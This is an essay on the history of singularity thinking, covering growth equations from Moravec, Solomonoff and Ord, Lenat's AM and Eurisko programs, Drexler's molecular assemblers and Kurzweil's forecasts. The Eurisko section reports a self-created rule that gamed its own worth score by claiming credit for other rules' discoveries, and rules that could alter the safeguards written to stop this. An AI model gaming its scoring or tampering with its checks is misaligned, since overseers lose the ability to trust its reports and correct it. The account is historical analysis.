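Moravec put people back into the picture. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let $W$ stand for the world's knowledge and $V$ for the speed of computers. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so $V = e^W$. His reason was that a better sorting method, a better processor design and a better type of circuit each multiply the benefit of the others. If people alone add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If people keep working at that rate and computers contribute in proportion to their speed, then

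$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 1 + V, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{1}{e^{-t} - 1}$$

Solomonoff counted time so that the infinity comes at $t = 0$ and earlier dates are negative. If people alone would double the speed of computers every two years, one unit of $t$ is about 2.9 years. Almost nine years before the infinity, computers are only 5% faster than they would have been without help from machines. Less than three years before it, they are 58% faster. An engineer watching for a singularity of this kind would therefore get a few years' notice at most.

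Moravec thought that $V = e^W$ was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If speed is proportional to knowledge, $V = W$, knowledge grows exponentially but does not reach infinity in a finite time. If speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, it does. This could happen if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge.

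Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact boundary. Any power of $x$ above 1 leads to infinity, as in the growth equation of the first section, but some growth laws are faster than $x$ and slower than every such power. One of them gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1 + \ln x), \qquad x = e^{\,e^t - 1}$$

Starting from 1, this solution passes 500 at $t = 2$ and reaches about $10^{64}$ at $t = 5$, but it stays finite at every date. Squaring the bracket changes the solution to $e^{t/(1-t)}$, which becomes infinite at $t = 1$. No measurement could distinguish a law whose solution always stays finite from a very similar law whose solution becomes infinite at a finite date.

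Hal Finney, who had presented similar mathematics, objected in the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec* that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating so many people and machines would get harder. Another contributor complained that such exercises were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

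In August 2026 Ord raised a different problem, which is that these equations are smooth and self-improvement isn't. An improved machine has to exist before it can work on the next one, so progress comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Let $T_n$ be the time that round $n$ takes and $g_n$ the amount that it adds to the machine's capability. His theorem is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

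$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} g_n \text{ is infinite}$$

The first condition is that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the second is that the total gain from those rounds has no upper limit. Both must hold, even if one is met by a wide margin.

Generation times have to shrink quickly, not just shrink. The table compares two schedules in which the first round takes two years and the second takes one. In the first schedule, each round takes half as long as the one before. In the second, round $n$ takes $2/n$ years, so the times run 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, 0.4 and so on.

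| Rounds completed | Years, if times halve | Years, if round $n$ takes $2/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 5.86 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.00 | 28.8 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | never |

In the last column, doubling the number of rounds always adds at least a year. For example, the hundred rounds from 101 to 200 each take at least a hundredth of a year. The total therefore grows without limit, though very slowly.

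The size of each gain matters little. If each round takes half as long as the last, a machine could gain 1 unit in the first round, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, and its capability would still become infinite at year four. On the slower schedule, its capability would never become infinite, even if every round multiplied it by a larger number than the last.

Ord thinks that generation times almost certainly have a minimum. In his examples, changing the software around an AI model takes seconds, finding a better way to train one takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes a system better, so he expects them to run out of improvements while the rest stays fixed. If rounds stop getting shorter and each one still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes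 exponential, as it did in Solomonoff's model above when the halving time hit a limit. Growth is then faster than before but does not reach infinity in finite time.

The theorem is convincing about infinities but gives little reassurance about speed. If each round doubles capability, the $2/n$ schedule produces a hundred doublings in just over ten years, a factor of about $10^{30}$. Ord adds that a steady tenfold speed-up of AI research, with no change in the shape of the curve, could be dangerous. He points out that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of data whether a process is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how the process continues beyond the data.

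### AM, the automated mathematician

All of these models start with machines that can do research. Solomonoff knew how far off such machines were. He reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, one of the earliest AI programs, to improve its own methods. He also wrote that Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but had not yet devised good rules for itself, though Lenat was optimistic.

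Eurisko grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), the program for which Lenat received his doctorate in 1976. He gave AM 115 basic concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what is worth trying. One rule was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to make a concept more general if it had too few examples. AM then modified and combined its concepts without a particular goal.

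AM started with sets and reached whole numbers, addition and multiplication. A rule about reversing interesting operations led it from multiplication to divisors, and a rule about extreme cases led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to run out of good concepts. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a magazine-style account based on interviews with Lenat, reports that 62.5% of AM's concepts were good at first, but less than 10% were later, when it was defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that rules written for sets did not suit arithmetic. He added a few new rules by hand, which helped slightly. He reasoned that a program could avoid this decline if it could write its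 own rules as it entered new fields.

### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stored each concept as a record with labelled slots for such things as the class it belonged to, who or what had created it, and its "worth" on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The program stored its heuristics as the same kind of record, so a heuristic that could generalise a mathematical concept could also generalise another heuristic, or itself.

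Eurisko worked in a loop. It selected a topic, took the most promising task from that topic's list, and ran the heuristics that applied to the task. Then it recorded the time taken and the results, and adjusted the worth of the concepts and rules involved.

Eurisko's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, in which players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Players chose about 50 features for each of up to 100 ships, so nobody could check all the possible fleets. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and gave the program a conventional fleet of twenty large ships to start from. The program then changed the fleet, simulated battles between the old version and the new one, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. This took about 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computer time.

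The result was a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Almost everybody else at the 1981 national championship brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko's fleet lost 50 ships in four exchanges of fire, while the opponent lost 19 out of 20. Most opponents resigned early. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, but Eurisko's general design rules still applied, and it won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he did not enter again.

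Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and he insisted that neither could have won alone. Every morning he read the night's results, deleted the rules he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He had never played the game before the tournament, so the unusual designs can hardly have come from his own experience. But the 60/40 split is an impression, and a run of the same length without his morning corrections would have measured his contribution much better.

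Lenat also acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes, not principles of naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Games suit this kind of search unusually well because a computer can simulate a battle in minutes and the rules determine exactly who has won. Lenat wrote that automated discovery in general works best where a program can run its own experiments and where people have explored very little.

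### Rules for finding better rules

Eurisko improved itself in small ways. While examining functions of Lisp, the programming language Lenat had used, it found that one equality test was a faster special case of another. It then replaced the slower test in parts of its own code. Some of these replacements were improvements, but most introduced bugs. Changes to the code that controlled the program as a whole always went wrong.

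Mathematics was the fairest test, since AM had failed there for lack of new rules. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200 that seemed interesting. Eleven of them were valuable new heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to reverse any operation that needs reversing even once. Lenat had built Eurisko to find powerful new rules specific to the field it was working in, but he reported, "sadly", that it had found none for set theory or number theory.

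Finding rules was also slow. Lenat estimated that testing a rule took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create a dozen concepts to judge the rule. In Ord's terms, the loop that mattered most for self-improvement had the longest generation time, and nothing Eurisko learned shortened it.

Two of the new rules went wrong. One of the first that Eurisko created quickly rose to a worth of 999, almost the maximum, but Lenat could not see what it did. It waited for other rules to make valuable discoveries, then added its own name to the list of discoverers. This required no motive, because the program kept whatever scored well. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent, because the rules could alter any safeguard he wrote. He eventually stopped the cheating by putting a small part of the code out of their reach, but this also meant that Eurisko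 could not improve the way it judged its own progress. The other rule marked all machine-made rules as terrible and due for deletion, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted.

### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat at first blamed AM's decline on missing heuristics. After six years of trying to generate them, he preferred another explanation. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and the computer scientist John Seely Brown argued that AM's success had depended on the language it was written in.

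AM stored each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. AM invented new concepts by changing part of an existing program. For example, the test for "a set whose members are all sets" is two lines long, and replacing "set" with "list" gives the test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, so a short Lisp program often corresponds to a concept that mathematicians would recognise. As AM's definitions grew from two lines to half a page, random changes stopped producing anything meaningful.

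Heuristics had this problem from the start. Some contained more than a page of code, and a random change to a page of code nearly always breaks it. Splitting each heuristic among many specialised slots reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko needed a new kind of slot for about every seven heuristics it found. It sometimes created these slots itself, but Lenat had designed many of them in the preceding years.

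If this explanation is right, Eurisko's ability to improve depended on a good notation, which was largely a human achievement. A program can use up the ideas that are easy to find in one notation and then need a new one, and finding it is harder than the problems the program has been solving. This is a plausible mechanism for the shrinking gains that Good left out of his argument. But Eurisko is only one program, and it ran on the very slow hardware of the early 1980s, so its history is weak evidence of how far a more capable system could go.

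The evidence for the explanation is also weak. Lenat derived his conditions for successful discovery from his experience with the two programs, then used those conditions to explain why the programs had succeeded or failed. He called this "an admittedly circular argument" that only new applications could test. A direct test would be to write AM's concepts in a language less suited to mathematics and see whether the share of good discoveries drops.

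Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued more broadly that AI research relied too much on large programs that looked impressive but whose theoretical content nobody had stated clearly. Their example was AM, whose techniques were obscure despite its performance. Other researchers could not build reliably on a result if they did not know which part of the program had produced it. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, agreed that AM had shown new and interesting behaviour but called it a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find the causes.

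Haase (1987), who was working on a successor called Cyrano at MIT, was kinder to Lenat in *Discovery Systems*. He noted that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. Still, he credited Lenat with going back to explain the problems of his own program, which he thought unusual because most AI projects were dropped after a few good examples. Both judgments seem fair. Lenat published his failures in enough detail for others to learn from them, but he left the reasons for them largely untested. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and he worked on it until his death in 2023.

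## Eric Drexler's Engines of Creation and the groups that spread the idea

Eric Drexler, an engineer affiliated with MIT, took Eurisko's winning fleets as a sign that computers would soon design real machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he combined automated design with molecular machines that can build copies of themselves. He argued that the two together would speed up engineering enormously, that nobody could prevent this, and that the democracies should therefore keep the lead. Nobody has built such machines, but small groups of enthusiasts spread his argument, and some later applied it to AI.

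### A billion atoms in seventeen minutes

Drexler proposed a machine called an assembler, which would hold a reactive molecule, bring it to a chosen spot and let it bond there. It could build almost any stable structure this way, piece by piece. He argued that this was possible because ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already build proteins from genetic instructions. He expected engineers to design proteins to serve as parts for a crude first assembler, which would then build better ones from tougher materials. Nobody could yet predict how a natural protein folds, but Drexler thought engineers could avoid the problem by choosing proteins that fold predictably.

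A single assembler is useless as a factory. If it places a million atoms a second, as Drexler assumed, it needs about 1.6 trillion years to build a kilogram of carbon, so it has to copy itself first. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint his calculation in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). He estimated that a machine able to copy itself, including a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and he allowed a billion to be safe. One copy then takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Since every copy makes further copies, the number of machines after $t$ seconds is

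$$N = 2^{t/1000}$$

The masses in the table assume that all the atoms are carbon.

| Time from the start | Number of machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 15.4 hours | $5 \times 10^{16}$ | 1 kilogram |
| 18.2 hours | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | 1 tonne |
| 38 hours | $3 \times 10^{41}$ | the earth |

The last row is a calculation, not a size the population could reach, because Drexler noted that the bottle of chemicals in which the machines float would run out long before then. Actual growth would follow a logistic curve, with a ceiling set by the supply of raw material and energy.

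The bottle also makes the copying easy. The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected that even bacteria depend on other organisms for food, and that lichens, perhaps the simplest living things that can live on their own, grow very slowly. He suspected that a machine able to live on anything would also have to copy itself slowly. Slow copying matters more for safety than for industry. If doubling takes a month, 36 doublings take three years instead of ten hours. That would still be a remarkable way to build factories, but it would give people time to notice a machine that had escaped.

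Copying at a fixed speed produces exponential growth, which has no singularity. Drexler expected AI to improve the designs as well, with his two technologies helping each other. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have had to wait for factories to build its successor. Drexler reasoned that an assembler's arm, about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, could move about fifty million times as fast, so building and testing would speed up along with thinking. If automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, he wrote, a country that used them for one year would gain a million years' worth of engineering.

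That figure is too high for work that depends on slow processes outside the laboratory, such as testing whether a drug is safe to take for twenty years. But the combination answers the objection about factories better than Good did. Marvin Minsky, who wrote the foreword, thought that fifty years of such progress could bring more change than all the centuries since near-medieval times.

### Four ways to stop it

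Drexler considered how people might stop the research and rejected each method.

| Method | His objection |
|---|---|
| Researchers refuse to do the work | Others will do it |
| One country or alliance bans it | A more repressive state takes the lead |
| All countries agree to a ban | Nobody can say where to stop or check who has stopped |
| One power imposes a ban by force | It must conquer states with nuclear weapons, then watch the whole world and restrain itself forever |

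Drexler took the treaty most seriously. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants, so a treaty can define them and inspectors can look for them. But biochemistry leads to assemblers in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military and economic benefits. A laboratory could also hide microscopic machines or a program, and eventually even a hacker in a basement might make the breakthrough.

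The 1972 treaty against biological weapons is a fair test, since germs are also small and the same laboratories can produce both weapons and vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which supports Drexler's point about inspection. But most countries seem to have kept to the treaty, and the Soviet Union never used its germs in a war. A ban can still be worth having if some states break it, unless a single violation is enough to cause a disaster.

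Drexler thought that with assemblers "a lag of a single day could be fatal". His replication example shows why. The machines double 86 times in a day, enough to turn one machine into about $10^{26}$ if the materials last.

### From "unstoppable" to "first"

Drexler expected a dangerous replicator to be much easier to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Whoever got assemblers first would therefore need time to prepare before anyone else had them. He proposed to use that time as follows:

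1. Keep the first replicators behind walls or in space, and design them to stop after a fixed number of copies.
2. Give the public limited assemblers, which make houses or computers but cannot make weapons or copy themselves freely. This leaves other groups with less reason to develop their own.
3. Give researchers sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a hair. If anyone tries to break in, a charge burns the contents.
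4. Destroy the records of how the first assemblers came about, to delay rivals.
5. Build "active shields", automatic defences that hunt down dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt down germs.

The plan works only if the leader's head start over the next power is longer than the time between the first dangerous replicator and a working shield. A cautious country that holds back gives up its head start to a reckless one, so the claim that nobody can stop the technology becomes a reason to develop it.

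A critic can accept that the technology is unstoppable and still reject this step, because trying harder to be first can reduce the head start $L$. If a crash programme saves the leader one year but frightens its rival into saving two, $L$ shrinks by a year. Drexler partly saw this, warning that the Soviet Union might attack if it discovered a secret programme. He wanted the democracies to look as unthreatening as possible and perhaps to offer the Soviets a role.

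He also expected the leader to use its temporary military advantage to stop opponents from catching up. It is hard to see how a country could plan to do this and still reassure its opponents. In the nearest precedent, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not use force to stop the Soviet programme. Some people, reportedly including von Neumann, favoured a preventive war.

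Drexler also treated inspection unevenly. He dismissed a ban partly because ordinary inspection would not work, but he thought joint development with the Soviets was at least conceivable, even though he admitted that the two sides would need about as much access to each other's laboratories as under a real ban. If rivals could agree to that much access, they could also use it to check that development had stopped or slowed.

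The physicist Mark Gubrud argued for arms control in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a Foresight conference. The paper also contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but that two roughly equal powers with self-replicating factories would have no stable balance, since each would fear that the other was about to pull ahead. Drexler and two co-authors had imagined a similar rivalry in *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*. In it, Japan, Europe and America race for the technology, and strategists who study the military possibilities "come away shaken".

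Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, agreed with Drexler that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might endanger the human species but, unlike Drexler, wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. To enforce this, he proposed a strong code of ethics for scientists and engineers and a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. His plan faces Drexler's objection that inspectors could not find microscopic machines or hidden software. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied in *The Invisible Future* (2002) that forecasters on both sides leave out how society responds, citing a physicist who had expected uranium to abolish class, cities and nations.

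In 1986 Drexler had compared banning the research to unilateral disarmament. In 2003, twelve years after the Soviet Union collapsed, he still argued that America could not risk abstaining, and he now compared merely failing to develop the technology to unilateral disarmament. Yet no government is known to have run a large programme to build assemblers in the forty years since the book appeared, probably because the work looked too difficult and uncertain to fund. Competition did little to make assemblers feasible, though it may be intense once a technology is within reach.

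### Smalley's fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, which the Foresight Institute quotes, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Even a simple reaction involves several atoms in a space about a billionth of a metre across, and each affects the others. An assembler would need a finger for each atom, but the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off.

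Drexler and Smalley debated this in four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News* under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler would hold a whole molecule, whose own bonds keep its other atoms in place, and that ribosomes and enzymes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

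Smalley answered that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water, and nothing that worked in water could make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If they worked without water, he said, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler then compared his system to a factory, where conveyors would carry the molecules and mechanical arms would press them together. He argued that most unwanted reactions would never happen because the molecules could not wander. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would choose a different reaction. Smalley thought the list of reactions that worked reliably this way would be "very, very short".

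Drexler was right about the fingers, and the ribosome refutes any general claim that machines cannot position molecules precisely. But the Foresight Institute overstates Smalley's concession when it reports that he had come to agree that assemblers could use something like enzymes. He granted this only to argue that such assemblers could make very little.

Smalley's question about which reactions would work was much better than his argument about fingers, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations. Reliability alone would be hard to achieve. If an assembler misplaces one atom in a million, a replicator of a billion atoms contains a thousand mistakes. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates or speed of such systems, and it recommended experiments.

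Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* and predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. No general-purpose assembler exists in 2026. In 2013 chemists in Manchester reported a small artificial machine that joins amino acids in a set order, but it takes hours to make each link, while a ribosome makes several a second.

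The first step of Drexler's route has gone much better. In November 2003, days before the exchange appeared, David Baker's group in Seattle reported a protein with a shape not found in nature, which had folded almost exactly as designed. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. But his proteins generally work in water, so they don't answer Smalley's objection.

Much of the money for nanotechnology went to work other than what Drexler had proposed. He told Open Philanthropy (2015), the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, that the word often referred to largely unrelated work on materials and small devices. Drexler also changed his proposal. *Engines* had introduced the phrase "gray goo" for replicators that spread out of control, but by 2003 he was describing desktop factories that would contain no free-roaming replicators.

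### L5, Foresight and the Extropians

Drexler learned from the space colony movement how to promote a technology that did not yet exist. Enthusiasts founded the L5 Society in 1975 to support the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plan for cities in space, and named it after a point where a colony could keep a stable position relative to the earth and the moon. Drexler joined as a student. The historian Patrick McCray, in *The Visioneers* (2013), groups O'Neill and Drexler together as people who made detailed engineering studies of a distant future and built a public following for it. Both men were responding to 1970s pessimism about limits to growth.

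In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. The institute says he is no longer associated with it. *Engines of Creation* found readers quickly. Moravec (1986) reviewed it in *Technology Review* that October, two years before *Mind Children* came out. Compute! (1987), a magazine for home computer owners, told its readers that replicators "could supplant all human endeavor". John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, recalled in Fourmilab's *Nanotechnology in Manufacturing* that he had followed the field since reading *Engines* and had tried to work out how to make money from it. Smalley read the book in 1991, and in his letters to Drexler he called it "the trigger event" for his own work in nanotechnology.

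Max More and Tom Bell, graduate students in Los Angeles, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. Extropians hoped to live indefinitely, distrusted government and expected technology to remove most human limits. The magazine published Moravec on minds in cyberspace and Hanson on the economics of copied minds, and the email list that More's group started in 1991 became the main place to argue about these ideas. Finney, Szabo and Bostrom all wrote for it, and Vinge's critics continued their discussion there in 1998. The historian Finn Brunton, in *Digital Cash* (2019), connects the group's interest in nanotechnology and in freezing the dead for later revival with its early designs for electronic money.

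Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager. He later recalled that a passage by Vinge, which he read at 16, had settled what he would do with his life. In 1996, at 17, he posted an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*, which begins with the argument from ever shorter doubling times that Ord credits to Solomonoff. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote around 1999, he wanted to hurry to create superhuman AI before nanotechnology arrived, because he feared that nanotechnology would lead to a catastrophic war. Drexler had wanted cautious countries to get ahead of reckless ones, and Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to two technologies. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, to speed up the creation of AI, but he soon came to think that hurrying was a mistake.

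### The charge of secular religion

Critics were calling nanotechnology a cult by 1990. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that engineers had inherited the hope of transcending the human condition from medieval Christianity. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* mocks the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil have the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which the present world is inadequate, a radical break is coming, and the faithful will live in a new world with perfected bodies.

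The resemblance is real, and More did not entirely deny it. In a 1990 essay in *Extropy*, he argued that people need the meaning and direction that religion gives them, and that a philosophy based on reason could provide both without faith or dogma.

The usual reply is that a resemblance to religion has no bearing on whether a forecast is true. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and the dream was not evidence that aeroplanes were impossible. This reply is correct but incomplete, because people who hope to live forever have a strong motive to believe that the necessary technology will arrive in time. The charge is therefore a good reason to trust their arguments more than their confidence.

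Some believers changed their positions when they met criticism. Drexler stopped proposing free-roaming replicators, and Yudkowsky gave up the aim for which he had founded his institute, which does not look much like defending a creed. Believers have held more firmly to the idea that the change would come within their own lifetimes.

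## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The change was expected to come within a lifetime, and Ray Kurzweil put dates on it. He had started forecasting to plan his own products. In 1976 his company introduced a reading machine for blind people, which scanned a printed page, recognised letters in almost any typeface and read the text aloud. It was about the size of a washing machine and cost tens of thousands of dollars. He later developed music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. Kurzweil recalled that an invention has to make sense when it is finished, because the world changes in the three or four years after work begins. He therefore tracked how fast chips, memory and communications were improving. The method suited the reading machine, which had become a program for a mobile phone by 2008.

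From 1990 he extended the same curves by decades and then by a century.

| Year | Work | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | A computer beats the world chess champion by 1998, and one passes for a person in conversation between 2020 and 2070 |
| 1999 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | The law of accelerating returns, and human-level machines by 2029 |
| 2001 | "The Law of Accelerating Returns" | Equations, and the singularity as the main subject |
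| 2005 | *The Singularity Is Near* | The date 2045 |
| 2024 | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Keeps both dates |

Kurzweil was late to adopt the word "singularity". His 1999 book mentions the technological singularity only in a single footnote, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he quoted von Neumann and Good and credited Vinge with the word, though he dated Vinge's use of it to a 1986 novel rather than the 1983 *Omni* column. He also wrote that his first book had ended with machines more intelligent than people, and that he had found it difficult at the time to see past that point.

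Much of Kurzweil's argument was familiar by 2001. He used Moravec's method of predicting when machine intelligence would arrive, but estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations a second. That makes $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. He also used a version of Moravec's thought experiment about replacing a brain piece by piece. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, and imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times cleverer and faster than today's, whose first project would be to make themselves cleverer still. His own contribution was to treat these developments as the latest stage of a process that began with the first living cells.

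Kurzweil was also calmer than Good or Vinge about losing control. He wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people were wrong to think they could shut it off. But he expected people to merge with their machines, so the new intelligence would still belong to human civilization. Superhuman minds, he thought, would use a trivial part of their power to serve those who declined to merge. He gave little reason to expect this. A machine derived from human designs can have different goals, and even an enhanced person might not care much about people who stayed as they were.

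### How the law works

The law has four steps:

1. Evolution, whether biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to create the next, so later stages take less time. Engineers, for example, design new computers on existing ones.
2. As a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on it. This raises the growth rate itself.
3. Each particular technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off.
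4. When one technology levels off, another takes over and starts a new S-curve from a higher level. The sequence as a whole keeps accelerating.

Computing was Kurzweil's main example. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth of these technologies, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

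The fourth step matters most, and it requires each successor to bring a large enough improvement. If each technology improves performance a thousandfold before it levels off, and the next is ready after 20 years, performance doubles about every two years for as long as new technologies arrive. If the next technology offers only a hundredfold improvement, and the one after that only tenfold, the overall trend levels off too. In 1963, Price had allowed that a new S-curve could start on top of an old one, but he did not think that another must always follow.

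Travel is a good counterexample, since nothing faster replaced the rockets of 1969. Kurzweil answered the usual objection that growth runs out of resources by arguing that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, and that neither is likely to run out soon. This may be true of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the next useful invention will arrive on time. People knew far more about engineering in 1990 than in 1969 and still travelled no faster.

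Some evidence also counts against the first step. Fisher and Severini cite research by economists suggesting that research productivity is halving about every 13 years. Growth has continued because companies and governments hired more researchers. Better tools help, but on these figures not enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems.

### The chart of computing costs

Kurzweil's best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He plotted how many calculations a second each could do per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Even on a logarithmic scale, the line curved upwards. By his figures, the computing power that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

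He fitted this formula to the data, where $Y$ is the year and $S$ is calculations a second for $1,000:

$$S = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(Y-1900)/100}\, -\, 11}$$

| Year | Calculations a second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | $5 \times 10^{16}$ | 11 months |
| 2045 | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 8 months |

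The last two rows are forecasts, and one of them can now be checked. Nvidia's $1,999 graphics card of 2025 cost roughly $1,080 in 2000 dollars and performs about $10^{14}$ ordinary calculations a second, 500 times fewer than the formula gives. This comparison is a little unfair, because Kurzweil assumed that computers after 2000 would use a simpler kind of calculation suited to neural networks. With the least precise arithmetic that neural networks use, the card performs nearly $2 \times 10^{15}$ calculations a second, still about 30 times fewer than the formula gives. The formula reaches these two levels in 2016 and 2020, so hardware was roughly five to eight years behind it.

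A delay of that size would not matter much by itself. The bigger problem is that computing has not kept accelerating along the chart's upward curve. According to the formula, the doubling time should have fallen below a year by about 2015. Researchers at Epoch AI, who studied graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2021, found that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only about every two and a half years. That is still exponential growth, and very fast by the standards of most industries.

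The sixth technology has not arrived in the form Kurzweil expected either. He was partly right about building circuits in three dimensions, since manufacturers stack memory in many layers. But nobody sells computers made of nanotubes, and most of the gains since 2001 have come from finer silicon circuits and chips that do many calculations at once.

### Fast growth without an infinity

Despite the name, Kurzweil's singularity is not a point where anything becomes infinite. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates would stay finite, though extraordinarily large. The mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), shows how his model avoids an infinity. It uses the same borderline growth law that Moravec had tried in 2003. In simplified form, the equation is

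$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\ln A$$

where $A$ is the level of knowledge or technology. To solve it, let $u = \ln A$. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = ku, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = u_0e^{kt} \quad\text{and}\quad A = A_0^{\,e^{kt}}$$

Kurzweil called the growth double exponential because the logarithm of $A$ grows exponentially. If $A$ starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every ten years, $A$ reaches 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty, $10^8$ after thirty and $10^{16}$ after forty.

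Kurzweil justified the logarithm by comparing knowledge to a network. The number of users gives the factor $A$, and the network's value to each user, which rises only slightly when the network doubles in size, gives the factor $\ln A$. Ord arrived at the same equation for AI researchers by assuming that each becomes slightly more productive as their numbers grow. He considers it plausible but fragile, since any tendency for ideas to get harder to find would make the growth less explosive.

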